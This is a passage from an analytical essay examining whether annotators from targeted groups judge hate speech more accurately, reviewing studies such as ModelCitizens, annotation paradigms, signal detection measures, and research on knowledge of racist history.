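Some researchers have looked for group differences and found almost none. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues compared the labels of women and men on four tasks: recognising emotions in headlines, judging how similar two words are, rating the sentiment of a text, and deciding how committed a speaker is to a claim. To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, they reassigned the annotators to two groups at random, thousands of times where there were enough annotators. The only significant difference was that men chose the sentiment labels "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women did. Neither women nor men agreed significantly more with their own gender than with the other.

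Biester and colleagues warn against applying this result to hate speech, which none of the four tasks involved. People might well agree on whether a headline is sad but disagree about an insult aimed at one of them. The result is still some evidence against the idea that demographic groups see every text differently.

A 2018 study, *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, tested whether women and men judge hate speech itself differently. They judged 400 assertions about women and rated the extreme cases consistently. Whether people agreed with an assertion was strongly related to how hateful they found it, much as in Sap and colleagues' results. A man and a woman who both reject a claim about women may therefore label it the same way.

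Individual differences can also outweigh demographic ones. In *Not Just Who or What*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) studied about 4,000 sentences, each containing a word that can be an insult, such as "shrink" for a psychiatrist. Three annotators, from a pool of 48, judged whether the word was hateful in each sentence. The researchers then measured how strongly various features were associated with departing from the majority label, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1:

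| Feature | Strength of association |
|---|---|
| Annotator's gender | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Annotator's ethnicity | 0.07 |
| What the word is about, such as appearance or behaviour | 0.07 |
| Which individual annotator it was | 0.14 |
| The individual annotator combined with what the word is about | 0.29 |

Hoeken and colleagues conclude that disagreement depends more on the combination of annotator and word than on either alone. For example, annotators who rarely labelled anything hateful disagreed with the majority fairly often over words about appearance or social class, but less often over words about kinship. Part of the jump to 0.29 is probably an artefact, because this measure tends to rise when researchers split the same labels into hundreds of small categories. The study also did not match annotators to the groups that the words insult, so a weak effect of ethnicity across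 all the words could hide a strong effect for ethnic slurs.

### Eight groups rate posts about themselves

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from members of the targeted group with labels from other people. The team recruited 828 annotators in the United States to label posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Six people rated each post, three from the group it was about and three from outside. Nitesh Goyal and colleagues had earlier made this kind of comparison for Black and LGBTQ+ people, but *ModelCitizens* covers more groups.

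Annotators rated how toxic each post would be to the group on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic. They collected about 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts. The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5 percent of the posts.

This figure is hard to interpret by itself because panels of three people can disagree by chance. Suppose everyone, inside or outside the group, has a 70 percent chance of calling a certain post toxic. If each panel decides by majority, two panels will disagree 34 percent of the time, even though the groups do not differ. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, since chance would produce about as many in one direction as in the other.

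Suvarna and colleagues use *missed harm* for harm that in-group annotators see and out-group annotators do not, and *amplified harm* for harm that outsiders see in a post the in-group considers benign. One post in the dataset reads "All asians love kung fu movies." If Asian annotators called it toxic and others did not, that would be missed harm. Another reads "lesbian is a sexual identity, not a sexual behavior." If straight annotators called it toxic and LGBTQ+ annotators did not, that would be amplified harm. Both definitions take the in-group's view as the standard, which is an assumption, not a finding.

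Overall, outsiders called posts toxic more often than members of the targeted groups did, especially posts about Black people, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The pattern reversed for posts about Asians, where outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. The two kinds of disagreement were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Total disagreement was highest for posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people.

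Suvarna and colleagues suggest that outsiders overestimate harm to some groups because Americans have become more sensitive about them. The wording of the task may also have contributed. An annotator rating a post about her own group can consult her own reaction, while an outsider has to guess how other people would feel and may prefer overestimating harm to missing it.

Neither explanation accounts for why posts about Asians were different. Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that people may not recognise a flattering stereotype as harmful, such as the belief that Asians are high achievers. This could explain some of the missed harm, but Suvarna and colleagues did not test it. Perceived competence doesn't seem to explain the difference. Americans tend to stereotype Asians as competent, so the results of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues would lead us to expect more hate labels from outsiders,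 not fewer.

All 6,822 posts in this dataset are machine-generated. The researchers took 2,520 of them from Toxigen, a collection of statements about minorities, choosing about equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones. They then had the language model GPT-4o write two Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile and one benign. After they removed unconvincing conversations, the remaining 4,302 made up the rest of the dataset.

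The statements therefore have no real speaker or community behind them, so an annotator cannot use her knowledge of how people in her community talk to each other, or recognise a friend's joke. In-group knowledge might make a larger difference on real posts. Disagreement might also be less frequent in an unbalanced sample from an ordinary platform, where most posts are harmless.

For posts about Asian and Black people, in-group and out-group annotators agreed more when they saw the surrounding conversation. For the other six groups, they disagreed more, mainly because out-group annotators missed more harm. Disagreement may have increased because a conversation contains more allusions for in-group annotators to recognise.

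**Classifiers.** Suvarna and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to label posts as toxic or harmless. They trained separate versions on labels from different annotators and tested them all on 669 posts, with the in-group's labels as the gold labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both groups | 74.9% |
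| In-group | 75.2% |

The researchers take this as a sign that in-group labels may be more reliable. But the test measured agreement with the in-group, which gave the in-group version an advantage. Even so, that version got only about two more posts right than the majority-vote version and about 19 more than the out-group version. Training on any of these sets of labels produced most of the improvement.

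Existing tools matched the in-group poorly. OpenAI's moderation tool agreed with in-group labels on 63.6 percent of the posts and Perspective on 58.6 percent. About 40 percent of the dataset is toxic, so labelling every post harmless would have scored around 60 percent. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that developers may have relied too much on out-group labels. That doesn't fit well with their other results, because out-group annotators mostly flagged too much by the in-group's standard, while these two tools mostly flagged too little. Some of Perspective's errors may come from the high cut-off the researchers chose, a score of 0.7.

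### Real posts on a larger scale

Results from a larger collection of real posts are similarly mixed. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed about 136,000 labels that 8,472 crowdworkers gave to comments from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each of 29 characteristics, such as being Muslim or a woman, they compared how people with and without it labelled comments attacking people who have it.

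The labels differed significantly for 16 of the 29. In 10 of these, group members flagged more hate against their own group than outsiders did, and in six they flagged less. This is weak evidence for a general tendency, since a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses almost a quarter of the time.

Most of the differences were also mild. Giorgi and colleagues measured direction by looking only at the labels on which two groups differed:

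intensity = (cases where the group chose the more hateful label − cases where it chose the less hateful one) ÷ all cases where they differed

An intensity of 1 would mean that the group always chose the more hateful label, and 0 would mean that the differences cancelled out. Most results were between −0.25 and 0.25. At 0.25, members of the group choose the more hateful label in five out of every eight disagreements. The differences were much larger for a few groups, including transgender people, older people and Mormons.

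Some of the strongest effects concerned hate against other groups. Transgender women disagreed with other annotators about comments on gay people only 16 percent of the time, but when they did, they almost always chose the more hateful label. Men also tended to flag more hate against gay people than other annotators did, although they flagged less hate in general. Younger annotators flagged less than older ones. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that young people may be used to the rough language of social media.

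In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (May 2026), Ostrowicki and Plisiecki also analysed the same collection, using 44,813 labels for comments about people of colour. White annotators gave slightly higher hate scores on average than annotators of colour. Larimore and colleagues had found a small average difference in the opposite direction, with White raters slightly more positive about tweets on Black Americans.

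Ostrowicki and Plisiecki also tested whether the two groups responded to different words, and found that they mostly did not. Slurs and comparisons with vermin predicted high scores from both groups. Differences between the groups explained only 1.9 percent of the variation remaining after accounting for the shared pattern and the average gap. Where the groups did differ, White annotators seemed to respond more to open hostility, such as words for killing or disease, and annotators of colour more to language that depends on context.

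That contrast is what the advantage thesis would predict, but it changed when the researchers repeated the analysis with a different method of representing words as numbers. They again found a small difference between the groups, but in different kinds of language. They recommend treating these themes as ideas for further research. They also counted every label as independent, even though each annotator labelled many comments, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

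The choice of posts strongly affects how much the groups appear to differ. The study design in *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses only posts that someone unfamiliar with the subject would pass over but that a person with experience of the targeted group would plausibly understand differently, and it excludes slurs and open calls for harm. The paper describes effects measured on these posts as an upper bound on what a general collection would show. A random sample with a lot of obvious abuse and harmless chatter will make the groups look alike, because almost everyone labels such posts the same way.

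### Missing hate is half of the pattern

The argument from standpoint theory to annotation often starts from the worry that a majority of outsiders will miss hate. These comparisons support that worry for some posts and suggest the opposite for others:

| Posts | Who saw more harm? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Black Americans | Non-White raters, very slightly (more negative scores) | Larimore and colleagues |
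| Anti-Black posts | Black annotators, slightly | Sap and colleagues |
| Posts in African American English | No significant difference by race | Sap and colleagues |
| Machine-written posts about Asians | In-group | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Machine-written posts about Black people, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and women | Out-group | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Comments about people of colour | White annotators, slightly | Ostrowicki and Plisiecki |

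The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers asked different questions and defined the groups differently. But the results vary too much to support a simple rule that targeted people see more hate. Even for posts about Black people, the direction of the difference depends on the kind of text. Sap and colleagues chose five anti-Black posts, while Suvarna and colleagues included many harmless statements, which gave outsiders more chances to see harm where the in-group saw none.

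The advantage thesis also covers harmless remarks that outsiders mistake for abuse, so amplified harm is not evidence against it. A Black annotator might flag a stranger's "Strong Black woman!" under the story about the nurse and accept the same words from a friend, while an outsider does the opposite. Each would flag one comment, so a comparison of averages would show no difference between them.

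This also means a dataset builder cannot solve the problem with a stricter standard. If she counts a post as hateful whenever any one of five annotators flags it, she will catch more of the hate that only an in-group annotator recognises, but she will also mislabel more of the harmless posts that only an outsider finds offensive.

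## How can anyone tell whose label is right?

The advantage thesis presupposes that there is a right answer about how to label a comment. Annotators who disagree about the wedding comment have no equivalent of the bill that the two friends in Toole's restaurant can add up again. The group comparisons had the same problem. To go further, a researcher needs a view of what makes a label correct, and people who work on hate speech datasets disagree about that.

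### Hate as a social fact

Cercas Curry and colleagues think hate is a fact about a society, while offence is a personal experience. Only the annotator knows how offended she is. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at a burning American flag, and neither is mistaken. Whether a statement is hateful depends on whether it carries a stereotype that exists in the culture at the time. Stereotypes are shared, so researchers can catalogue them, and a person can know one without believing it. On this view, "women need to be protected" is sexist even if a particular woman doesn't mind hearing it.

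This distinction could explain some disagreements. Two annotators may both see the stereotype in the nurse comment and differ only in how much it bothers them. If the form has a single box for "hateful or offensive", the data will show them disagreeing about hate when they don't. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore want builders to collect the two labels separately. The distinction could also explain why Sap and colleagues found a racial gap in ratings of offensiveness but no significant one in ratings of racism.

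If hate is a social fact, the advantage thesis is an ordinary claim about accuracy and could be false. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept a strong form of the location version. They write that annotators, whatever their training, are largely competent only within their own lived experience. They cite Harding for this, although she held that anyone could start thinking from women's lives. They also suggest that some wrong labels arise because people who agree with a statement may not want to call it racist, since that would make them racist too.

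Whether a post contains a stereotype is an unreliable criterion for hate speech. It would include a post that repeats a stereotype about women drivers in order to mock the stereotype, but exclude "I hate all of them." Cercas Curry and colleagues could instead use the United Nations' definition, which they quote and which covers attacks as well as stereotypes, but annotators disagree about which remarks are attacks.

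A harder problem is whose culture sets the norm. If the majority's culture does, a stereotype that the majority considers harmless counts as harmless. Cercas Curry and colleagues reply that the borders of racism or sexism are fuzzy and that drawing them takes continuing negotiation with the communities concerned. This is reasonable, but it changes the thesis from a claim that marginalised annotators are better at recognising hate to a claim that their communities should help define it. If targeted communities have some authority over the definition, this doesn't make any particular member good at applying it.

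### Labels as opinions or as applications of a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, deny that there is a single objective truth about what is hateful. They think dataset builders should decide what the labels are for. Descriptive annotation suits a researcher who wants to know what people believe, while prescriptive annotation, with its single written rule, suits a platform that has to enforce its policy. They consider neither better in general, but they criticise datasets that do neither properly.

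They tested the difference by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The table gives each group's average agreement and its Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
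| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no useful difference, and the annotators who received it seem to have relied on their own views. A builder who supplies only a paragraph of definition may therefore think annotators are applying a rule when they are giving their own opinions.

The advantage thesis hardly applies to descriptive annotation, in which annotators report what they personally feel. Nobody is better placed than the annotator to do that, so a gay annotator and a straight one who disagree about the wedding comment can both be correct. Low agreement therefore isn't necessarily a fault. The builder still has to choose whose opinions to survey, but that choice is about representation.

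Under prescriptive annotation, the thesis becomes that targeted people apply the rule more accurately. They could do so even when the guidelines are detailed, because applying a rule can take background knowledge. If the guidelines prohibit implying that gay people are a danger to children, annotators still need to know that old accusation to apply the rule to the wedding comment. Guidelines also have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

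Targeted people might contribute more by helping to write the labelling rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that dataset builders who choose which belief to encode may disregard marginalised people's beliefs if those people have no part in the choice. High agreement among annotators doesn't rule this out, since they can apply a flawed rule consistently. A critic who calls the resulting labels mistaken needs a standard other than the rule, and Röttger and colleagues don't supply one. Their approach does let people read and challenge the rule, whereas the beliefs behind a majority vote stay hidden.

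The form of the question can also matter. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues on dress codes and other rules. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited, perhaps because they were thinking of the person who would get into trouble. Similarly, an annotator might agree that a comment contains a stereotype but decline to call it hate speech, particularly if she expects the platform to ban its writer.

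### Many valid labels

Perspectivists, the third group, keep annotators' differing labels because they regard the differences as information. Fleisig and colleagues, who review this work, argue that sometimes there is no single correct label, either because the task is too vague or because reasonable people can understand it fully and still disagree.

They also distinguish two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but she isn't necessarily prejudiced. If she belongs to the affected community and knows more about the context than the other annotators, the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice.

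If an average can be prejudiced, then some labels are better than others, which doesn't fit well with the idea that every label is valid. A perspectivist who holds that all labels are equally valid has to reject the advantage thesis, because an annotator who recognises a racist stereotype and one who believes it would both be right. For this reason, Cercas Curry and colleagues object to treating hate speech as subjective.

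Most perspectivists don't need to go that far. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". This weaker view allows several reasonable labels for the nurse comment and rules out others. The advantage thesis would then be that people with the relevant standpoint choose unreasonable labels less often. Fleisig and colleagues complain that perspectivists rarely state the limits of acceptable disagreement or whether some people's views should count for more. They want builders to decide openly how far a task should be "democratic", with everyone's view counting equally, and how far it should be "expert-driven", with lived experience as one kind of expertise.

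In practice the camps are closer than their principles suggest. Zeerak Talat co-wrote both Fleisig and colleagues' paper and Cercas Curry and colleagues' defence of hate as a social fact. A builder can also keep conflicting labels without believing they are all correct. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is useful in objective tasks too. When two doctors disagree about whether an X-ray shows a fracture, one of them is wrong, but both opinions are worth recording until someone finds out which.

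### The circularity problem

Anyone who thinks that annotators can be wrong needs a standard to check their labels against. One obvious standard is the judgement of the people a post is about, which the *ModelCitizens* study used as its gold labels. This standard cannot show that in-group annotators judge better, because it makes them right by definition. They would score 100 percent even if they labelled posts at random, and outsiders would be marked wrong whenever they disagreed.

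Using separate panels removes only part of the problem. Suppose one panel of gay annotators produces the gold labels, and the researcher scores a second gay panel and a straight panel against them. The second gay panel can now make mistakes, and would score about 50 percent if its members guessed at random. But if gay annotators tend to share a misconception, the second panel will get credit for it, because the test measures how well each panel predicts what gay annotators say.

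If a builder wants to know whether a comment would drive gay readers out of a discussion, it is reasonable to use gay annotators' labels as the standard. But scores measured against those labels become misleading when someone cites them as evidence that gay annotators are better at recognising hate.

Critics of the advantage thesis can make the same mistake by scoring annotators against majority labels, which penalises anyone who recognises something the majority missed.

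The standpoint version can also be circular in another way. A researcher might decide who has reached a Black feminist standpoint by checking who finds a stranger's "Strong Black woman!" demeaning. Her definition would then guarantee that everyone with the standpoint finds it demeaning. Bright's worry about academics who decide in advance what marginalised people should think applies here. To avoid the circularity, she has to identify the standpoint by something other than the labels, such as whether the annotator has taken part in consciousness-raising. Builders who hire activists as expert annotators need similar care, because they may be choosing the activists partly for the labels they expect to get.

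### Sensitivity and threshold

Counting how much hate each annotator catches doesn't show who labels best, even with a good answer key, because someone who flags every post will catch all of it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, deals with this by separating sensitivity from threshold. It assumes that each post gives an annotator an impression of hatefulness, which is stronger on average for hateful posts. Sensitivity is how far apart the annotator's average impressions of hateful and non-hateful posts are. The threshold is how strong an impression must be before the annotator labels a post hateful.

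Researchers calculate both from two percentages. Hits are the share of hateful posts that the judge flags, and false alarms are the share of harmless posts that the judge flags:

sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

threshold = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84. Here are three invented judges:

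| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 1.68 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Judge A catches far more hate than Judge B mostly because A has a lower threshold for flagging posts. Their sensitivities are close. If B kept the same sensitivity but adopted A's threshold, B would flag about 78 percent of the hateful posts and 22 percent of the harmless ones, almost the same as A. With only 100 posts of each kind, such a small difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance.

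Plain accuracy can mislead here too, because it depends on how many of the posts are hateful. Suppose judges A and B each label 1,000 posts. If 100 of the posts are hateful, A makes 200 mistakes and B makes 130. If 500 are hateful, A still makes 200 but B makes 250. The ranking reverses even though each judge is as likely as before to mislabel a hateful post or a non-hateful one.

The advantage thesis predicts annotators like Judge C, who catches as much hate as A but wrongly flags half as many harmless posts, and catches more hate than B without flagging more harmless posts. Most of the comparisons of in-group and out-group annotators reported only which group flagged more or gave higher scores, so they can't show whether a group judges like C or like A.

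The moderator of a forum for gay teenagers might reasonably prefer A's low threshold to B's higher one, because missing an attack there would be worse than removing a harmless joke. That preference concerns which mistakes to risk. A builder could get much the same result by telling B to flag anything doubtful, but that instruction wouldn't give B the sensitivity of C.

### Answer keys from outside the circle

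To measure sensitivity, a researcher has to know which posts are hateful without relying on the annotators she is comparing. There are several possible sources for such a key, and each has a weakness:

| Answer key | How a test could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documented facts | Mix real episodes or accusations from a group's history with invented ones, and ask which are real | Tests background knowledge, not the reading of a post |
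| Authors' stated meaning | Ask people what they meant by their own posts, then ask annotators to work it out | Authors may lie, or may not see what their words imply |
| Known coded terms | Include signs such as the triple brackets that antisemites put around Jewish names | Covers only codes that someone has already worked out, and some Jewish users have adopted the brackets in defiance |
| Later consequences | Check whether a comment led to open abuse or drove its target away | Many hateful posts have no visible effect, and harmless ones can attract abuse |
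| A written rule | Have a separate team apply detailed guidelines, and score annotators against the result | The rule may leave out the harm in question |

Some of these keys suit certain posts better than others. Stated meaning would work for the wedding comment, because its writer might admit anonymously to having meant that gay men are dangerous. It would fail for the nurse comment, whose writer would probably report sincere admiration. A researcher could use two or more keys and check whether the same annotators do well on each. If they did, the result would be hard to attribute to a weakness in any one key.

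### The Marley hypothesis

The closest existing test, *The Marley Hypothesis* (Nelson, Adams and Salter, 2013), uses documented facts to examine why White Americans see less racism around them than Black Americans do. Psychologists had mostly attributed this gap to White Americans wanting to deny racism or Black Americans wanting to find it. Nelson and colleagues proposed that White Americans also know less about past racism.

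*Researcher correlates awareness of racism to knowledge of U.S. history* (University of Kansas, 2013) reports that 199 White and 74 Black students took part in the study. In it, Adams calls it remarkable that people in mainstream American society manage to stay ignorant of this history. His comment is close to what Mills wrote about white ignorance.

*The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity* (Nelson, 2010), the dissertation behind the study, gives fuller figures for a slightly larger sample of 309 students. The students marked 30 statements about Black history as true or false and rated how certain they were. Some statements described real racist acts, such as the assassination of the civil rights campaigner Medgar Evers. Others were plausible but invented, such as the claim that Paul Ferguson was shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football. Nelson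 counted a "true" answer only if the student was at least fairly certain of it.

| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Real racist events accepted | 75% | 50% |
| Invented racist events accepted | 30% | 31% |
| Average sensitivity | 1.44 | 0.62 |

(Nelson averaged the students' individual sensitivities, so the last row differs from what the formula gives for the percentages above it.)

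The Black students resemble Judge C more than Judge B. Nelson included the invented events because an earlier version of the quiz could not rule out that Black participants said yes to any story about racism. A readiness to say yes would have raised their percentages for both real and invented events, but only the percentage for real events was higher. The Black students therefore knew more on this quiz, and a difference in threshold cannot explain their advantage. The answer key came from historians rather than from either group.

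The students then read 14 descriptions of possible racism in the present and rated, from 1 to 7, how far racism was responsible. In one, a server attends to all the White customers before the only person of colour. Black students gave higher ratings both for isolated incidents like this (5.86 against 4.87) and for policies and institutions (5.31 against 3.76).

Knowledge of past racism accounted for part of this gap. When Nelson controlled for it, the link between race and ratings fell by about a fifth for policies and institutions (from 0.53 to 0.43) and by a quarter for isolated incidents (from 0.36 to 0.27). The quiz also covered Black achievements, and the Black students knew much more about those too. But that knowledge was hardly related to seeing racism in the present, so general knowledge of Black history does not fully explain the link between knowing about past racism and seeing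 it today.

The comparison is flawed because the White students all attended the University of Kansas, while many of the Black students came from Howard or Xavier, which are historically Black universities. Nelson notes that many such universities require courses in African American studies, so the Black students might have known more because they had taken courses that any White student could in principle take. This fits Dror's weak version of the thesis. The Xavier data are also old, because Nelson collected them before Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005.

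### Replications

Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring history, denying racism*, repeated the comparison among Black and White students at the same racially diverse university, which removes the largest flaw. Again, the White students knew less about past racism, and this helped explain why they saw less systemic racism today.

Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2018), in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, ran two replications at another institution in another region, with 420 students in all. Neither found a significant difference between Black and White students' knowledge of historical racism, and the gap was much smaller than in the earlier studies. Differences in knowledge therefore could not explain the gap in perceptions of racism. Strickhouser and colleagues suggest that the institution or the region may account for the different result.

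The most recent study, *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression* (Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam, 2025), tested 205 Black and White participants on the history of voting rights. Knowledge of that history helped to explain the racial gap in perceptions of racism, but only among participants with a strong racial identity.

Phia Salter co-wrote all three studies that found a racial gap in knowledge playing a part, while the separate team found none. Her involvement is no reason to dismiss those results, and two of the three studies used new participants and new designs. But a builder can't assume that a Black annotator will know more history than a White one from the same university.

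Knowledge of past racism also varies a good deal among White Americans. *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022), which Ethan Zell worked on after the failed replication, covers 463 White adults. The Republicans knew less about past racism than the Democrats and saw less racism in the present. Knowledge partly explained the difference in how much racism they saw in individual cases. These results agree with Sap and colleagues' finding that annotators' beliefs predict their labels better than race does. If knowing history helps people read posts, a short history quiz might be a better way to choose annotators than asking their race.

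### From a history quiz to a post

The evidence for that is thin. The quiz had an answer key, but the 14 descriptions of present-day cases did not. For example, the server might have overlooked the last customer by accident. So the studies show that people who know more history tend to perceive more racism, but not whether they perceive it more accurately.

In an earlier pair of experiments, described in Nelson's dissertation, she and her colleagues used an invented newspaper story about a plot against Black officials. In the second experiment, some White participants first read about real abuses, including the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. These participants found the invented plot more plausible than did people who had read about Watergate or had read nothing. Their response was reasonable, since they had just learned that the government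 had done similar things. But the story was false, so believing it counts as a false alarm in signal detection terms. Reading about the abuses may have lowered the participants' threshold without improving their sensitivity.

Later lessons raise the same doubt. Bonam and colleagues taught some participants how American housing policy had discriminated against Black people, and those participants then acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group. Rojas Melo Silva and colleagues tried a lesson on racism in voting policy with 243 people. It worked best on those with a weak racial identity, and White participants who identified strongly with their race saw *less* racism after it. Motive may be part of the reason. In an experiment that Nelson cites, White participants who had affirmed their own worth became more willing to see racism without being taught any history.

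The connection between knowledge and perception is also weak. Nelson analysed Black and White students separately and found correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between knowing about past racism and seeing racism in the present, so knowledge accounted for roughly 4 to 12 percent of the differences in perception within each group. Black students who took more pride in their racial group saw more systemic racism, but they didn't know significantly more history.

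Interpreting a post also takes skills that the quiz didn't measure. Knowledge of history helps directly with the wedding comment, but the nurse comment depends on a stereotype rather than a historical event. The quiz included nothing like a reclaimed slur or an affectionate joke, so it could not test whether Black students are better at recognising harmless speech.

A more direct test would give annotators both a quiz on the history of anti-gay accusations and a set of comments to label, whose writers had privately stated what they meant. Some of the comments would be hostile, and others would use similar words harmlessly. If historical knowledge helps people interpret comments, the annotators who did well on the quiz should flag more of the hostile comments without flagging more of the harmless ones.

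## Does belonging to a targeted group make someone a good judge?

Standpoint theorists themselves say that belonging to a targeted group is not enough to make someone a good judge. Engelstad (2025) writes in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression* that the theory has to say more than that people with different experiences know different things, which is trivial, without claiming that a social background confers knowledge automatically, which is false. If it did, a woman of colour would understand how racism and sexism combine simply because she is a woman of colour.

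Annotation researchers sometimes read the theory as claiming more than Harding did. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, attribute to it the view that only people with relevant lived experience can recognise subtle abuse. That view would make experience necessary, but it doesn't imply that experience is sufficient, which is what a dataset builder assumes when they recruit women to label sexism and ask them nothing else.

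The philosopher José Medina argues that privilege tends to make people arrogant, lazy and closed-minded about how others live, while oppression tends to make them humble, curious and open-minded. If he is right, we might expect members of a targeted group to be good judges. Medina allows for exceptions, but Engelstad thinks even the general pattern is too simple, because oppression can cause similar faults in other ways. Someone who spends all her energy on getting through the week may have none left for questioning what people say about her, and someone who has always been treated as inferior may trust other people's judgement too much.

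### Internalised oppression

Philosophers call it *internalised oppression* when people absorb demeaning ideas about their own group. Scholars of ideology use the broader term *false consciousness* when people accept beliefs that justify the social order that harms them. Engelstad suggests that such beliefs can be comforting. She quotes the philosopher Susan Brison, a survivor of rape and attempted murder, who observes that it can hurt less to blame yourself than to believe that you could be attacked anywhere because you are a woman. Challenging the social order is also tiring, and people who do it may lose the support of family and friends.

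Engelstad imagines a poor single mother who blames herself for her difficulties because that keeps her going. When her child is older and she has time to think, she starts asking why nurseries cost so much and why her employer was so inflexible. If she had labelled the comment "Single mums should have thought about it first" at both stages, she might have marked it harmless the first time and hateful the second, although she belonged to the same group and remembered the same events.

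Similarly, a Black woman who believes that Black women are naturally tough may read the nurse comment just as an outsider would. This would make her worse at recognising posts that rely on that stereotype, but she might still be very good at recognising other kinds.

Engelstad cites the psychologist John Jost, who reports that 40 to 50 percent of people in disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show implicit (unconscious) bias against their own group. It is hard to say how often this bias makes them misjudge hate speech, because a person with an implicit bias may still recognise an insult. The philosopher Jules Holroyd adds that an individual's bias often changes from one test to the next, even though the average for a group stays fairly stable. Such a test therefore wouldn't work for screening annotators.

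Engelstad adds *epistemic hopelessness* to the list, by which she means the sense that there is no point in even trying to understand one's situation. She distinguishes it from a reasoned conclusion that the situation is hopeless, since reaching that conclusion takes effort that a person in this state sees no point in making. She also distinguishes it from depression, which privileged people can have too, because epistemic hopelessness is a response to having one's needs repeatedly ignored. One of her examples is the Crow people, whose way of life depended on hunting buffalo and ritual warfare. After the move to a reservation made both impossible, they were left without the concepts they needed to explain what was wrong with their new life.

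An annotator who has reported abuse to platforms for years without getting a reply might know the coded insults better than anyone and still label quickly and carelessly, because she doesn't expect her answers to matter. Engelstad argues from philosophy and historical cases, so how often this happens is an open question. Engelstad thinks that groups can help, since members who compare experiences find it easier to trust their own judgement, though a group can also become overconfident. Annotators who label alone don't get that help, but they also avoid the risk of becoming overconfident as a group.

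### Using internalised oppression to dismiss people

The danger in this line of thought is that anyone can use it to dismiss what a marginalised person says. In *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, Dular and Ward describe this as a familiar move in philosophy, where a critic responds to a defence of the advantage thesis by saying that oppressed people can't have an advantage because internalised oppression exists. One of their examples comes from Lidal Dror, who asks whether the thesis can be true given oppressed people's poorer education and their motives for believing false things.

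Dular and Ward accept that some people internalise oppression, but they say critics offer no adequate evidence that oppressed people generally do. They also think that dominant groups are much more likely to hold these oppressive beliefs. For example, some women believe that a woman's value lies in her looks, but many more men believe it.

They add that people may go along with a norm without believing in it. A mother may leave her job because her husband earns more, not because she thinks women belong at home. Paid annotators may also go along with norms they don't believe in. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine crowdworkers for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*. Most put the task instructions ahead of their own views because they wanted to get paid. One said the people who set such tasks "are not looking for my opinion". If a gay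 crowdworker labels the wedding comment harmless, he may have internalised the old accusation against gay men, or he may be guessing what the client wants.

Most of Dular and Ward's paper is about the harm the argument does. They argue that it makes decisions harder for oppressed people and gives others an excuse not to believe them, though they don't think it destroys oppressed people's trust in their own judgement. As an example, they cite opponents who cast doubt on what trans men say about themselves by claiming that trans men are really women who have internalised misogyny.

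This part of their case gives people a reason to use the argument carefully, but a harmful argument can still be correct. Jost's figures are also the kind of evidence they ask for, though implicit bias is not the same as belief. Their comparison with dominant groups is a better reply, because the advantage thesis is also a comparison. If 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men believed a stereotype about women, women would still judge posts about it better on average.

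A builder should not diagnose annotators from their labels. If she overrules a gay annotator's "harmless" label because she thinks he has internalised homophobia, and her only evidence is the label itself, then no label she disagrees with could ever count against her own judgement.

### Twenty-one judges of reclaimed slurs

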